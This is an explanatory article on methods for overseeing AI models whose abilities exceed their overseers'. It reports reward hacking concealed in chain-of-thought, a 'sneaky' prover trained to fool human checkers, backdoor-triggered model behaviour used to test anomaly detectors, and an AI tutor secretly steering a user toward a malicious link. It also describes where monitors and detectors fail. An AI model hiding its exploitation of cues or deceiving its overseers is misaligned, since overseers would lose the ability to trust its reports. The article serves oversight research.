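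Translating a model's internal states into language could help an overseer who lacks the model's ability. For example, a translation might describe a chest X-ray model's internal state as "probably a Black patient". A radiologist could not confirm this from the image, but would learn that the model might be using race. Researchers could then alter that part of the state to see whether the diagnosis changed. However, a translation can only use words that people understand, so it may be vague or misleading if the model's concept has no human equivalent, as in the vault problem's ontology mismatch.

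### Flagging an unusual internal route

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by comparing the model's internal state with those recorded when the model was working normally, without interpreting any of them. It flags answers that the model reached in an unusual way. For example, an image classifier might answer "airplane" because it detected wings, or because someone had trained it to give that answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The internal activity may differ between the two cases even though the answer is the same. In the vault problem, a detector might flag the prediction that the diamond will stay visible if the predictor reached that prediction by accounting for a fake.

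Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models trained to behave in two ways. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

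One of the simpler detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the normal average, allowing for how much each number usually varies. If the numbers vary independently, the squared distance is

*D*² = Σ ((*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is a number in the new state, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its normal average and standard deviation. If the average is 10, a value of 16 adds 9 to the total when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1 when it is 6.

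The best detectors had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94. These detectors also used the unlabeled test cases, and detectors that used only trusted data did somewhat worse. The detectors worked even on questions where both modes gave the same answer, so that an overseer who saw only the answers could not tell the modes apart. But no detector worked for every model and task. On tasks other than arithmetic, average AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

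Even a detector with an AUC of 0.94 leaves the overseer a lot to check. With 10 anomalies among 1,000 answers, it might catch eight of them while flagging 10% of the normal answers. The overseer would have 107 flagged answers to investigate, and 99 would be false alarms. Running several detectors may not help much, because Johnston and colleagues found that detectors tended to perform poorly on the same datasets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a different signal, based on the degree to which trusted examples account for an output, to complement methods that examine the internal state.

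The overseer does not need to perceive the cue for this to work, but they do need a set of cases in which they trust the model's method. A shortcut that the model already used in those cases will look normal. For example, if a model used the bedside view to help diagnose every trusted X-ray, the detector would not flag it for doing so again. A detector might also flag a model that had correctly found a cancer from an unusually faint sign, so someone still has to find out whether a flagged difference is a mistake.

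### Training models to state their cues

When a hint changes a model's answer, the model often leaves the hint out of its written reasoning. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues tried to correct this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first trained a model on examples of reasoning that acknowledged the influence of a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where new hints pointed to wrong answers that would earn a high reward.

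| Training before reinforcement learning | Acknowledged the cue afterwards | Followed the cue without revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| To state the cue | 94% | 6% of answers |
| None | 11% | 88% of answers |
| To resist the cue | 1% | 99% of answers |

The figures imply that all three models followed the cue in most of their answers. Training the first model to state the cue therefore exposed the exploitation but did not prevent it, and most of its answers were still wrong. Training a model to resist cues gave the worst result, because the model still exploited new cues and its answers almost never disclosed this.

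The method clearly helps an overseer who would understand a cue but might not notice its influence. It is less promising for cues that people cannot perceive, because someone has to know what the cue is to write or check the training examples. A model may also be unable to report accurately how it reached an answer. For example, Claude described carrying the one when it had added two numbers in a different way.

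### Solutions that people can check

A person can sometimes check an answer that they could not have produced. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained models to make such checking easier. A "helpful" prover wrote correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" prover wrote wrong solutions designed to look right, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart. Each prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, which was retrained after each round.

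As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training also produced a model that was better at fooling people. Training for clarity also limited the helpful prover's accuracy, which improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. The solutions of the model trained only for correctness became harder for people to check.

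This approach can work when overseers cannot solve a problem themselves but can follow each step of the solution. The experiment tested an easier case, in which the evaluators were short of time but could presumably do grade-school mathematics. Perception is a harder case because it may have no steps to follow. A model that detects a faint cancer can write a clear argument about the scan, but the radiologist still cannot see the sign the argument depends on.

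### Debate and critiques

In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human overseer decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which human judges answered questions about stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote them. Judges who saw a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the answers. But the judges were able to read the stories and lacked only access to them, so quotations could supply the missing text.

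*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested people whose existing beliefs might interfere with their judgment. Participants assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either one AI adviser or two advisers who debated each other. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10%, but the benefit was smaller for people with skeptical beliefs.

A critique is a simpler form of help, in which a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique computer code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

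Critiques suit problems in which a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with many bugs, which someone can confirm by running the code. Debate also depends on reaching a claim that the judge can check. Two systems could argue indefinitely about whether a scan contains a faint sign of cancer, and a radiologist who could not see it might choose the more persuasive one. A biopsy or a later scan would settle the argument, but the radiologist would then be relying mostly on the test result rather than the debate.

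### Showing people the model's best guesses

Many overseers get only the model's answer and a short explanation rather than a debate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether people could improve on a model's judgments with this kind of help. The questions covered expert knowledge, factual research, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer from several people was correct on 49.9%.

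People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect system for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. The best system that Xu and colleagues tested chose according to how confident each side was and scored 69.3%. That is 0.4 points more than the model scored alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

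Xu and colleagues then took 122 questions the model was unsure about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
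| People's accuracy with two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Adopted the model's suggestion | 77.0% | 61.0% |

The gain in the last column could be due to chance. The adoption rates show that people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. At those rates, about 43% of the suggestions they adopted came from questions the model had answered correctly, compared with 38% if they had adopted every suggestion. When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestion were right 28.9% of the time. Those who adopted it were still right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

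Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by pointing someone to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious problems, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem themselves. This kind of help therefore fails when the overseer cannot check the answer, and sometimes when they could but checking takes too much effort.

Breaking questions into smaller parts was no more reliable. The model split each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy on the long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but every answer about deception was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

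Without help, people were better than the model at noticing social manipulation in these transcripts, such as a tutor trying to get someone's email address, but worse at noticing technical threats. Sending each kind of case to the person or the model, depending on which is better at it, would be more promising than relying on confidence. The participants were not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best current models, so experts working with a stronger model might get quite different results.

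### Teaching people where a model fails

An overseer who cannot check an answer may still know that the model is bad at that kind of question. An earlier study taught people which kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong, and found no improvement in their accuracy when working with the model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone can correctly decide not to trust the model and then get the question wrong themselves.

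Researchers use two numbers to judge whether a pattern in a model's errors is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, including 20 on the test's 60 fraction questions. The fraction pattern then has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 20/40, or 0.5, the minimum that Stringham and colleagues used. On one set of school mathematics problems, five patterns met this standard for GPT-3.5 Turbo and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%, so there may be less to teach about better models.

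Twenty people predicted whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail on a set of questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, then repeated their predictions for the same questions. Eighteen improved overall, but results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
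| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit the questions. The study had no control group that took the test twice without being taught, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after online participants had often misunderstood the task.

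Overseers can learn when a model is likely to fail even if they cannot check the ability it is using. A radiologist who cannot tell what a model is detecting in an image could still learn that it often fails on bedside X-rays. But someone must first find that pattern by comparing the model's answers with a reliable answer key, then describe it in terms that people can apply. If the key comes from radiologists who miss faint cancers, overseers may learn to distrust the model on the cases where it is better than those radiologists.

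### AI systems as overseers

An AI overseer could have an ability that human overseers lack. A second model might detect the same faint cancer, read the same million-token record or recognize the same author. But it might also make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that this risk is growing.

Suppose a model and an AI judge each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they share about 10, and the judge can catch the model's other 90. If their error consistency, κ, is 0.5, they share 55, and the judge can catch only 45. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so its test score would not reveal the difference.

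Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on labels from a weaker overseer model improved more when the two had complementary knowledge. A developer choosing an AI judge should therefore compare its errors with those of the model it will judge, on questions with known answers. But this comparison cannot cover questions that nobody can answer reliably, where people would most like to use the judge.

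Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a specialized assistant model on many experiments about another model's behavior. People could ask it, for example, whether a chain of thought determines an answer or rationalizes one the model has already chosen. The assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data to answer it. This research plan has not yet been shown to work, but it would give people experimental evidence to check, which is better than having only the assistant's opinion. For example, a radiologist who cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray can still understand an experiment in which changing a diagnostic model's internal signal for race changes its diagnosis.
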